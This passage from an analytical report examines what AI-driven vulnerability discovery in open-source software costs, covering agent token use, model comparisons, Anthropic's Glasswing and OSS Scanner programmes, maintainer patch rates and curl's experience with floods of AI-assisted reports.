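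The average of about $10 per reproduced candidate is also misleading, because 113 of the 144 candidates were in Flowise and n8n, two tools for automating office work. A candidate in OpenSSL cost $443, more than 100 times as much as one in Flowise. Foundations most want to secure heavily reviewed libraries like OpenSSL, so $443 is probably a better guide to what they would pay, even though it comes from a single result.

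All of these results are only candidates, because models wrote the tests and judged the attacks, and Korda and Evron don't say how many of the 144 the projects' maintainers accepted. The filter may also have thrown away real flaws. It relies partly on patterns typical of web applications to recognise where input enters, and the simulated attacker could use only a browser. This suits Flowise, but OpenSSL receives its input from other programs in many different ways. Korda and Evron also say they didn't design the tool to find missing resource limits or mistakes in following a protocol.

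### Where the tokens go

Even with a known starting point, a model spends most of its tokens understanding the code. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, October 2026) analysed 200 runs in which four agents tried to trigger flaws in open-source projects. The agents used 43% of their tokens navigating the code and another 17% reasoning about a suspected flaw and how to trigger it. These two tasks were also the main difficulties in the 67 runs that failed.

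The four agents each attempted the same ten tasks. Three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but their costs differed greatly. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, used GPT-5.5.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
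| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

With the same model, the most expensive agent cost 11 times as much per solved task as the cheapest. Lu and Chen suggest that EnIGMA and Cybench wasted tokens because they cut off older parts of the conversation and then had to repeat the analysis. The comparison is rough, since each agent tried each task only once. A real search would cost more, because the benchmark uses code with known flaws and the agents were told which entry point to examine.

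Attempts to reduce the cost often failed. Lu and Chen added four existing cost-saving methods to the agents and compared the results with the original runs. The agent still succeeded at a lower cost in only 39 of 160 runs. One method, Revelio, identifies likely flaws before the main model starts. It cut the cost of Codex's main model by 39%, but this extra step cost more than it saved, so the total rose by 15%. However, Codex then solved all ten tasks instead of eight, so its cost per solved task fell slightly, from $2.68 to $2.48.

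Lu and Chen's method helps the agent keep notes on how input reaches a dangerous operation, so it doesn't have to work this out again. On 20 tasks, the method cut total costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode without reducing the number of successes.

### Whether cheap models can find the same flaws

If small models could do this work as well as Anthropic's best, scanning would cost almost nothing. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they can do much of it, and that the value comes mostly from the system around the model, which chooses the code, checks the findings and deals with maintainers. His company, AISLE, sells such a system.

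Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small or cheap models. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The OpenBSD flaw was harder: one small model explained it fully, but another reported the code as safe.

Fort's test skipped the most expensive part of the search, which is finding the right function among thousands. He acknowledges this and says a well-designed system would isolate the code before asking the model about it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much difference this makes by giving five models the entire file containing each flaw, eight times per model. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 attempts, and none of those three answers explained the flaw completely. The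 models did much better when they saw only the faulty function. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time, though no model explained the OpenBSD flaw reliably.

Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, and its experiment doesn't settle the question either. Semgrep used a simple prompt, while Anthropic's model could run the program to check suspected bugs. Because Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview under the same conditions, the tools and the number of attempts may explain some of the difference. Both companies' results are consistent with using ordinary software to narrow the search first, as OpenAnt does.

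False alarms are a bigger problem for cheap models. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Fort tested six models on that code, three times each. The models wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 attempts, and only one was right every time.

Repaired code closely resembles the faulty version, so the error rate on ordinary functions is probably much lower. But even a low rate would be expensive across a whole library. If a model read all 15,232 of OpenSSL's functions, using 5,000 tokens on each at $0.11 per million, the scan would cost about $8. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the functions, specialists would have about 150 candidates to check. At the rates in the invented example (eight hours each at $150 an hour), this would cost about $180,000. A better model or an automatic test could remove most of these candidates first,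 and Fort himself argues that the surrounding system must do so. The scan's total cost should then include that filtering.

Carlini and colleagues compared models more directly, although they tested only Anthropic's own. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 minor crashes and one more serious crash. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and a handful of more serious ones, and in ten cases it took complete control of the program.

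At the time, Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. If both used about the same number of tokens, each minor crash cost less than half as much to find with Opus. But Opus never took control of a program, so its lower price did not help find the most dangerous flaws. A scan's value depends mostly on serious flaws, so the more expensive model may well be the better buy for heavily tested code.

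Cheaper models can still find real bugs as part of a larger system. Using Opus 4.6 alongside fuzzing, Bajaj and colleagues found around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers. One had been in the code for over four years. The model picked out related functions and directed the fuzzer towards them, which is much cheaper than having it read all 30 million lines. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and found three more vulnerabilities. This is better evidence for his argument than the isolated functions were, but without the cost of the search, it doesn't show that his approach was cheaper.

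### Newer models and falling prices

Other large AI companies now have their own scanners. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* announced one based on GPT-5 in October 2025. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026 and made it free for a month to business and education customers. Korda and Evron credit a Google system, Big Sleep, with finding subtle memory errors that traditional testing had missed.

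Anthropic's prices have fallen quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tenable's bill was based on the price of a later model, Mythos 5, which cost $10 and $50. The newest version starts at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If cache prices fell in proportion, Tenable's month of scanning would have cost about $104,000 at the April price and would cost $33,000 now.

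A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because a newer model may use more tokens or a sponsor may run it more often. Trent Brunson, director of research and development at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens without realising it and get little useful information. His firm, which came second in DARPA's competition, offers a free alternative, so he has an interest in the comparison.

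If the OpenBSD search used the same number of tokens today, it would cost about $6,400 instead of $20,000. Having specialists spend eight hours checking each of its roughly 24 to 48 findings would cost $29,000 to $58,000. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly says that progress in Anthropic's wider programme now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what the models find.

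## From AI finding to released fix

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of what happens after an AI model finds a flaw. When it began on 7 April 2026, about 50 partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals for that search.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

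Six outside security firms check the model's candidate flaws, prioritizing those that look most severe. They try to reproduce each one, rate its severity if it is real, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them.

The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* and from Anthropic's first progress update. The November figures are the latest on Anthropic's dashboard. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

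| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check (included above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports had gone to 281 projects by May and 680 by November. In the 23 weeks between, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week, so the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The outside firms checked about 190 candidates a week. At that pace, they would need another three years to check the remaining candidates, even if the model found nothing more.

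Maintainers are also answering a smaller share of the reports. They had acknowledged 91% by May but 71% by November, and an acknowledgement means only that they replied. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch by November, and recent reports explain only part of the low rate. The 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those early reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be higher only if Anthropic has since removed some of the early reports as duplicates.

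Maintainers fix serious flaws first. By May, Anthropic had reported about 530 flaws rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%), compared with only about 2% of the other flaws it had reported. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

Much of the money spent on checking has not yet led to a report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through them. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many real ones. At the rates in the invented example (eight hours per candidate at $150 an hour), checking 6,376 candidates would cost about $7.7 million, or roughly $12,000 for each of the 629 patched flaws. The cost per patched flaw will fall as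 more patches arrive.

### The dispute over the number of fixes

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, is much harsher. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. He called this "a staggering failure".

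The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed those details. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Many of the 7,349 entries are still little more than hashes, although VulnCheck describes them all as "made public".

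*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks the ledger's entries down into 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings, 193 not yet reported, 4,866 reported and 217 fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard. The two lists therefore seem to cover the same reports, and about 400 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched are probably still marked as reported in the ledger.

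The dashboard total has also grown much faster. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By November, the dashboard total had risen by 208 to 629, and the ledger total by 15 to 217. The dashboard total is the better estimate of how much maintainers have fixed. It may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patches itself.

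However, fewer than 629 fixes may have been released. On the dashboard, Anthropic describes these patches as released, but in the glossary of *About this dashboard* (2026) it says only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that maintainers have added it to the code but not yet published a new version.

VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, using advisories, Linux kernel changes and other public records. This is good evidence that far more than 217 flaws have become public, but it isn't a count of fixes either. Maintainers fix some flaws without requesting a CVE number, and one flaw can receive two, as happened with a FreeBSD flaw on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity points out that the 442 are about 0.5% of the CVEs published in 2026 and that attackers are known to have used only two. The 0.5% share is a poor measure of Glasswing's value, because the CVE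 catalogue covers all kinds of software and the share doesn't account for severity.

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and it counts a finding that matches an already known issue as withdrawn. By those definitions, the jump in duplicates doesn't show that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them, although Garrity saw it as confirmation of an earlier warning that they would. Garrity had found other evidence that this does happen, in 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

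These duplicates still cost money because somebody has to recognise them. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably include thousands of repeats.

Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. The German website KIberblick gave the most detailed reply in *Glasswing* (2026). It defended the figure of 629 and added that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own software. Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical by May, but gave no total for how many they had fixed.

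Both sides have something to sell or promote. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws in open-source code. KIberblick says it checks every finding before reporting it and that 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects now have fixes. This suggests careful checking helps, though the sample is small and the count is KIberblick's own.

### Real flaws and serious ones

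The 94.2% true-positive rate applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms have checked, which are not a random sample. As of May, Claude had rated about nine in ten of the checked candidates high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of candidates that Claude considers less severe.

Reviewers and maintainers have agreed less often with Claude's severity ratings. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Claude rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

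Maintainers often have information that the model lacks, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. But they rate a flaw mainly when they publish an advisory, so the flaws in this comparison may not be typical. If maintainers would rate about half of the 629 patched flaws as serious, Glasswing had led to fixes for roughly 320 serious flaws in open-source code by November. At the rates assumed above, the outside checks alone would have cost about $24,000 per serious flaw fixed.

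### OSS Scanner and unchecked reports

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that searches a project's code for free and sends the results to its maintainers without waiting for a human to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had been able to check only about 6,000.

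The arrangement resembles Google's OSS-Fuzz. A maintainer submits a contact address and instructions for building the software, and Anthropic decides whether the project is important enough to include. Other AI agents check the model's findings before the maintainers receive them in a bundle. Each report explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed patch where possible. Two days after the launch, nine projects had enrolled, including Bitcoin Core, the package manager Homebrew and nvm, according to KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026).

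The early results are good. Professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects that an early version had rated high or critical. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. KIberblick objects that the testers normally check Anthropic's reports for the company, and that nobody has published a similar check of medium and low findings, which could create much of the routine work.

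The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL received 74 reports, of which 72 were valid but only five led to CVEs. Their success rate is 97% if any valid report counts and 7% if only CVEs do. curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities.

Duplicate reports may have been a larger problem than invalid ones. By 8 October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Poireault. On 2 November, its dashboard showed 3,225 unchecked reports, after the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures cover the same reports, about a third of the reports maintainers received were duplicates or were later withdrawn.

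Unchecked reports might still reduce the total cost of a fix. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it immediately. Suppose the maintainers in the invented example check all 40 candidates themselves and, because they know the code, need two hours for each. At $100 an hour, their checking costs $8,000 instead of the $48,000 the foundation paid specialists. The total falls from $110,000 to $70,000, or about $7,800 per serious fix.

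| | Specialists check first | Maintainers check |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's cost | $68,000 | $20,000 |
| Maintainers' cost | $42,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost per serious fix | $12,200 | $7,800 |

Almost everyone would accept this trade if the foundation passed some of its savings on to the maintainers. Otherwise, the maintainers would do more unpaid work. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. KIberblick objects that this helps the projects that need it least, while a library that two people maintain in their evenings still has to wait for Anthropic to check its flaws.

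The terms also put most of the risk on maintainers. According to KIberblick, maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch, and Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. Unchecked reports have no disclosure deadline, so a real flaw could go unnoticed among them.

### Owners who scan their own code

Organisations that scan their own software seem to fix far more of what they find. Mozilla searched one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner for business customers, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the average patch rate for the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported.

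Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company can tell its engineers to fix its own code, whereas an outsider has to report a flaw privately and wait for a maintainer, often a volunteer, to find the time. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla employs people who know the code and can release a new version, so the licence itself doesn't slow fixes down.

Neither figure is a fix rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many candidates these owners had to check, how many of the fixed flaws were serious, how many hours the work took or how many companies produced the 2,100 patches. If 700 companies used the service, they would have fixed an average of three flaws each.

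The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many volunteer-run projects, has tried to give them some of the advantages of owners. In August 2026, its staff and volunteers scanned 230 repositories in three days, using computing that Anthropic donated. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how 75 project committees first wrote threat models, which set out what their software trusts, what the people who run it are responsible for and which problems are out of scope. The foundation's security team reviewed each threat model before the scan.

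Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than those without one, because the AI model did less work rediscovering decisions the developers had already made. In the invented example, that saving is $4,000, enough to pay for 40 hours of a maintainer's time. If the threat model took longer than that to write, cheaper scanning alone would not cover its cost, but it could also save maintainers from reading irrelevant reports, which was van Gulik's complaint about the audit of Apache's web server ten years earlier.

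Apache also ranks the reports by urgency, based on how people use the software. A flaw with a high rating may rank near the bottom if it lies in code that nobody reaches. The foundation says there were few false positives but gives no figures, and it has not yet said how many flaws the projects have fixed.

### Six projects and 99 reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested a more labour-intensive approach with six open-source projects. The pilot, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

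A Microsoft model produced the findings, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual checks took about two days per project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), and 14 of those fixes had reached a released version. By early November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws in Anthropic's reports. The number of reports per project doesn't seem to explain the lower rate, because Anthropic sent each project an average of seven or eight, while the six projects here received 16 or 17 each.

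The extra checking and the proposed solutions probably helped. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image editor, said that just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, and that these reports made the work much more efficient. But all six projects had received money from GitHub's fund for open-source security, so their maintainers may have had more time for reports than most.

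Checking the six projects took about 96 hours if one researcher spent two days on each, or 672 hours if all seven researchers did. At $150 an hour, the checking cost between $14,400 and $100,800.

| | If one researcher checked each project | If all seven did |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 1 | 7 |
| Cost per fixed flaw | $260 | $1,830 |
| Cost per flaw fixed in a released version | $1,030 | $7,200 |

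These estimates leave out the cost of computing, GitHub's work on duplicates and the maintainers' time. They also cover flaws of every severity, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of fixing a serious flaw. The checking would still be cheap if it was the main reason for the higher fix rate, but its effect can't be measured without a group of similar projects that received unchecked reports.

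"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most 5% of the raw findings became reports. The raw findings included duplicates, and the researchers may have set aside real but minor flaws, so the low share doesn't mean that Microsoft's model is much less accurate than Anthropic's, which had a true-positive rate of 94%.

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck. The difficult part is fixing them, which depends on the maintainers' limited time.

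### Whether AI-written patches save money

If lack of time is the main obstacle, a model that writes good patches could be more valuable than one that finds more flaws. OSS Scanner already proposes patches for some of its findings, and each of Apache's reports included a separately reviewed patch. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that Claude Security also drafts patches, but a person has to approve each one before it goes into use.

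Models now write a usable patch most of the time when the flaw is already known. In *VulnResolver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which two AI agents study a flaw before a model tries to repair it. One agent gathers the relevant code. The other works out a rule the program should obey, such as never reading past the end of a list, and adds code to check it. It then reruns a demonstration of the flaw to see whether the program breaks the rule, and revises the rule if necessary.

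The system resolved 67.5% of the issues in a standard test, compared with about 34% for the best earlier system. In a smaller version of the test, it resolved 75% of the issues, but only 48.8% without the two agents.

Computing costs far less than a maintainer's time. Zhao and colleagues repaired fuzzing builds for $0.33 per success, and work in DARPA's competition cost $152 per task. In the invented example, a maintainer's 20 hours on a serious flaw cost $2,000.

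Whether draft fixes save money depends mostly on how often they are good enough. Suppose a maintainer needs eight hours to review, test and release a good draft. Suppose also that a bad draft takes four hours to reject, after which the maintainer spends the usual 20 hours writing and releasing a fix.

| Share of drafts that are good enough | Cost per serious flaw, free drafts | Cost per serious flaw, $150 drafts |
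|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,000 | $2,150 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $1,750 |
| 75% | $1,200 | $1,350 |

With these assumptions, free drafts save nothing if maintainers can use only a quarter of them. If they can use 75%, the average serious flaw takes 12 hours instead of 20, so they could fix all 12 serious flaws in less time than they spent on nine. Even if each draft cost $150, the total cost would be about $9,000 per serious fix, down from $12,200. Most of this saving comes from fixing the three flaws that would otherwise have stayed in the code.

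But passing a benchmark is easier than satisfying a maintainer. A patch can stop the demonstrated attack and still break another feature, miss a second route to the same flaw or make the code harder to maintain. According to KIberblick, OSS Scanner's terms include a warning that patches may be incomplete or damage the software.

Neither Anthropic nor Apache has said what share of its drafted patches people accepted. The 2,100 patches from Claude Security, for example, are only the ones that owners used. Maintainers accepted 29 of the patches from Zhao and colleagues' system, but those were short and easy to test. A patch to an encryption library would probably need much more review.

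## What vulnerability reports cost maintainers

The calculations so far use assumed hours for maintainers because almost nobody records the real ones. curl has one of the better public records. Stenberg, who has worked on it full-time since 2019, writes about its vulnerability reports nearly every week, so outsiders can follow how the work changed once AI made reports easy to produce.

### The work behind one report

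Someone first has to read the report. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, complains that each report now runs to hundreds of lines and often explains the same thing several times. The maintainers then try to reproduce the problem, check whether the documentation already warns about it, and decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

When a report proves valid, maintainers rate the flaw, patch it and backport the patch, as OpenSSL did with the flaw in its handling of encrypted messages. They also turn the finder's demonstration into a permanent test and search the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, because the public advisory has to list every affected version. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, its maintainers warn operating-system makers no more than seven days before the release.

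Maintainers can skip the later steps for a false report, but they have to do the first ones to discover that it is false. Stenberg analyzed one such report in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The faulty function it described didn't exist, the crash never happened, and the AI had made up the debugging session that supposedly showed it. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could use up all of that time.

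Duplicates take time too, especially when two finders describe the same flaw differently.

Some of the most tiresome reports are technically correct but unimportant. One finder reported that curl could accept the wrong certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would need a very unusual setup. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 but thought the risk was too small to warrant a CVE number. The finder appealed to MITRE, which oversees disputes about these numbers. Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* that MITRE contacted curl in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with the maintainers, more than six months after the fix.

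The appeals process also prevents curl from ignoring minor vulnerabilities, because someone else can assign a CVE number to a real one if the project refuses.

### From false reports to accurate ones

| Period | Reports to curl | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% real vulnerabilities |
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Most not security problems |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% real vulnerabilities |
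| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Higher than ever, in Stenberg's view |
| July 2026 | Intake closed | – |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | Mostly accurate |

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about a fifth of the vulnerability reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were obviously made up by AI. He suspected that AI had also written some of the others. The project stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026 to give people less reason to send bad reports (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026).

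From March, the reports became much more accurate, but their volume doubled. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above its level before AI. Better models probably explain both changes. Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain the increase in volume. By October, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI in some way, and false reports had almost disappeared.

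When more reports are accurate, maintainers spend less assessment time per real vulnerability. If a team spends a total of four hours assessing each report and 5% of reports are real vulnerabilities, it spends 80 hours on assessment per vulnerability. At 15%, it spends about 27 hours. But real vulnerabilities also need to be fixed, so a week of accurate reports can take more work than a week of false ones.

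By late May, the work was taking up almost all of Stenberg's time. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that 50-hour weeks were typical for him, that he was working more than ever before, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In June, he apologised to curl's mailing list for not merging more of the code changes other people had proposed.

### A month off, then public reports

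curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers reviewed changes they had neglected, improved the documentation and took time off. Customers with support contracts still got help, but nobody bought a new contract to keep access during the pause.

The curl maintainers had feared a flood of reports when they reopened in August. Only seven came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg's August emails. At the usual rate of more than one a day, over 30 would have arrived in July. Some finders may have given up or found that others had already reported the flaw. Others may have waited longer, since curl again had a long queue by early September. The pause was good for the maintainers, but it is unclear how much work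 it removed rather than postponed. It also left any unreported flaws in place for another month.

The next release, on 14 October, fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. Stenberg also had to adapt the fixes to three older versions, which took 55 separate patches, according to the October 16, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*. The October 9 issue shows that he prepared them the week before, while also attending a conference and giving a talk. If he worked his usual 50 hours, each patch took less than an hour on average. Customers pay for at least some of this work, because curl sells access to the repaired older versions.

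Days later, curl began receiving about ten reports a day. *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 says that he spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, and that they led the security team to change its policy. Since October 26, people who find low- or medium-severity flaws have had to post them on curl's public issue tracker, and only flaws rated high or critical stay private.

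In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that handling minor vulnerabilities in public doesn't reduce the work per report. He hopes that more people will share the work, and that outsiders will notice incomplete fixes before a release instead of just after it. The drawback is that attackers can also read the reports. curl already published its patches for minor flaws early, but without identifying them as security fixes.

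According to *Daniel's week* for November 14, 2026, the public tracker had received more than 50 reports by that date. Many probably came from a single batch of 45 that Anthropic's OSS Scanner had sent. Even if none did, the tracker was receiving only about three reports a day. October's rate of ten reports a day therefore looks like a burst, though private reports may have continued alongside the public ones.

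### Putting a price on the hours

The estimate below assumes that 15% of reports describe vulnerabilities, 43% describe ordinary bugs and 42% need no repair. The 15% figure is from April 2026, and the 43% figure is the average for earlier that year in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg said in 2025 that assessing a report takes three people half an hour each at the low end and four people three hours each at the high end.

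The repair times are assumptions. The middle figure of ten hours per vulnerability comes from the less serious flaws in the hypothetical example and includes time for the advisory, backports and release.

The low wage comes from an example by the firm Contrast Security that Stenberg quotes in his slides. An AI scan of a company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. This implies a wage of $72 an hour. The high wage is what the AI evaluation non-profit METR paid experienced developers in a 2025 study, according to the newsletter The Steady Beat (2025).

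| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a report | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Fixing and publishing a vulnerability | 5 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Fixing an ordinary bug | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| Hourly wage | $72 | $100 | $150 |
| Average time per report | 2.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 17.6 hours |
| Average cost per report | $190 | $680 | $2,640 |
| One report a day for a year | $70,000 | $248,000 | $963,000 |
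| Ten reports a day for a year | $700,000 | $2.5 million | $9.6 million |

The middle estimate is plausible for curl. Stenberg was spending almost all of a 50-hour week on seven or eight reports, which is more than six hours each, not counting his colleagues' time. The low estimate might suit a project that receives mostly false reports. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg said that each false report caused a couple of hours of work.

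At one report a day, the middle estimate comes to about 2,500 hours of work a year, or 1.4 full-time jobs. Ten times as many reports of the same quality would take 14 full-time people. The cost per confirmed vulnerability would stay at about $4,500, because the work and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities would both rise tenfold.

But curl can't suddenly hire 12 more people. Suppose its maintainers can spend 60 hours a week on reports. They can handle seven reports a week, which take 48 hours, but 70 would take 475. If they took them in order of arrival, they would finish about one in eight, and a serious flaw could wait months behind trivial ones.

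Sorting the reports by severity first would help a lot. Stenberg says over 90% of submissions quickly turn out to be below high severity. At 15 minutes each, sorting 70 reports would take 17.5 hours and leave at most seven that might be serious. The team could almost finish those in its remaining time, but it would have to leave the lesser flaws to other people or a later week. Curl's new policy takes roughly this approach.

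The cost per serious fix is much higher. curl had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-September, according to *Daniel's week* for September 18, 2026, and the October release added 24. Only one of these 69 was high severity. At $4,500 for each confirmed vulnerability, maintainers spent about $310,000 worth of time per serious fix. The low and high assumptions give $90,000 and $1.2 million. These figures exclude the value of the other 68 fixes and of the ordinary bugs. Still, the middle figure is well above the cost per serious fix in any of OSTIF's audit programmes, even before counting what the finders spent.

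### Beyond curl

In April, Stenberg asked other developers whether they were seeing the same increase in good AI-assisted reports. People from 27 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and the Apache web server, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people with too many reports were probably more likely to answer, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to curl. Several other projects also took a break from reports that summer, and the other security teams he belongs to saw no slowdown in July.

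A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers found similar pressure from proposed code changes. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of these changes were low-quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Burnout was the biggest AI-related worry for maintainers of these large projects, while those of smaller projects worried more about code quality.

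The survey doesn't measure vulnerability reports, and its category combines bad code with AI-written code that may be good. Respondents who use AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%, though it helped less with complex work. These are their own estimates, and few developers time themselves with and without a tool. Three-quarters of maintainers already use AI to help check what they receive.

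curl has also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, because it was receiving many more that AI had at least partly written. Some contributors seemed not to understand the changes they were submitting.

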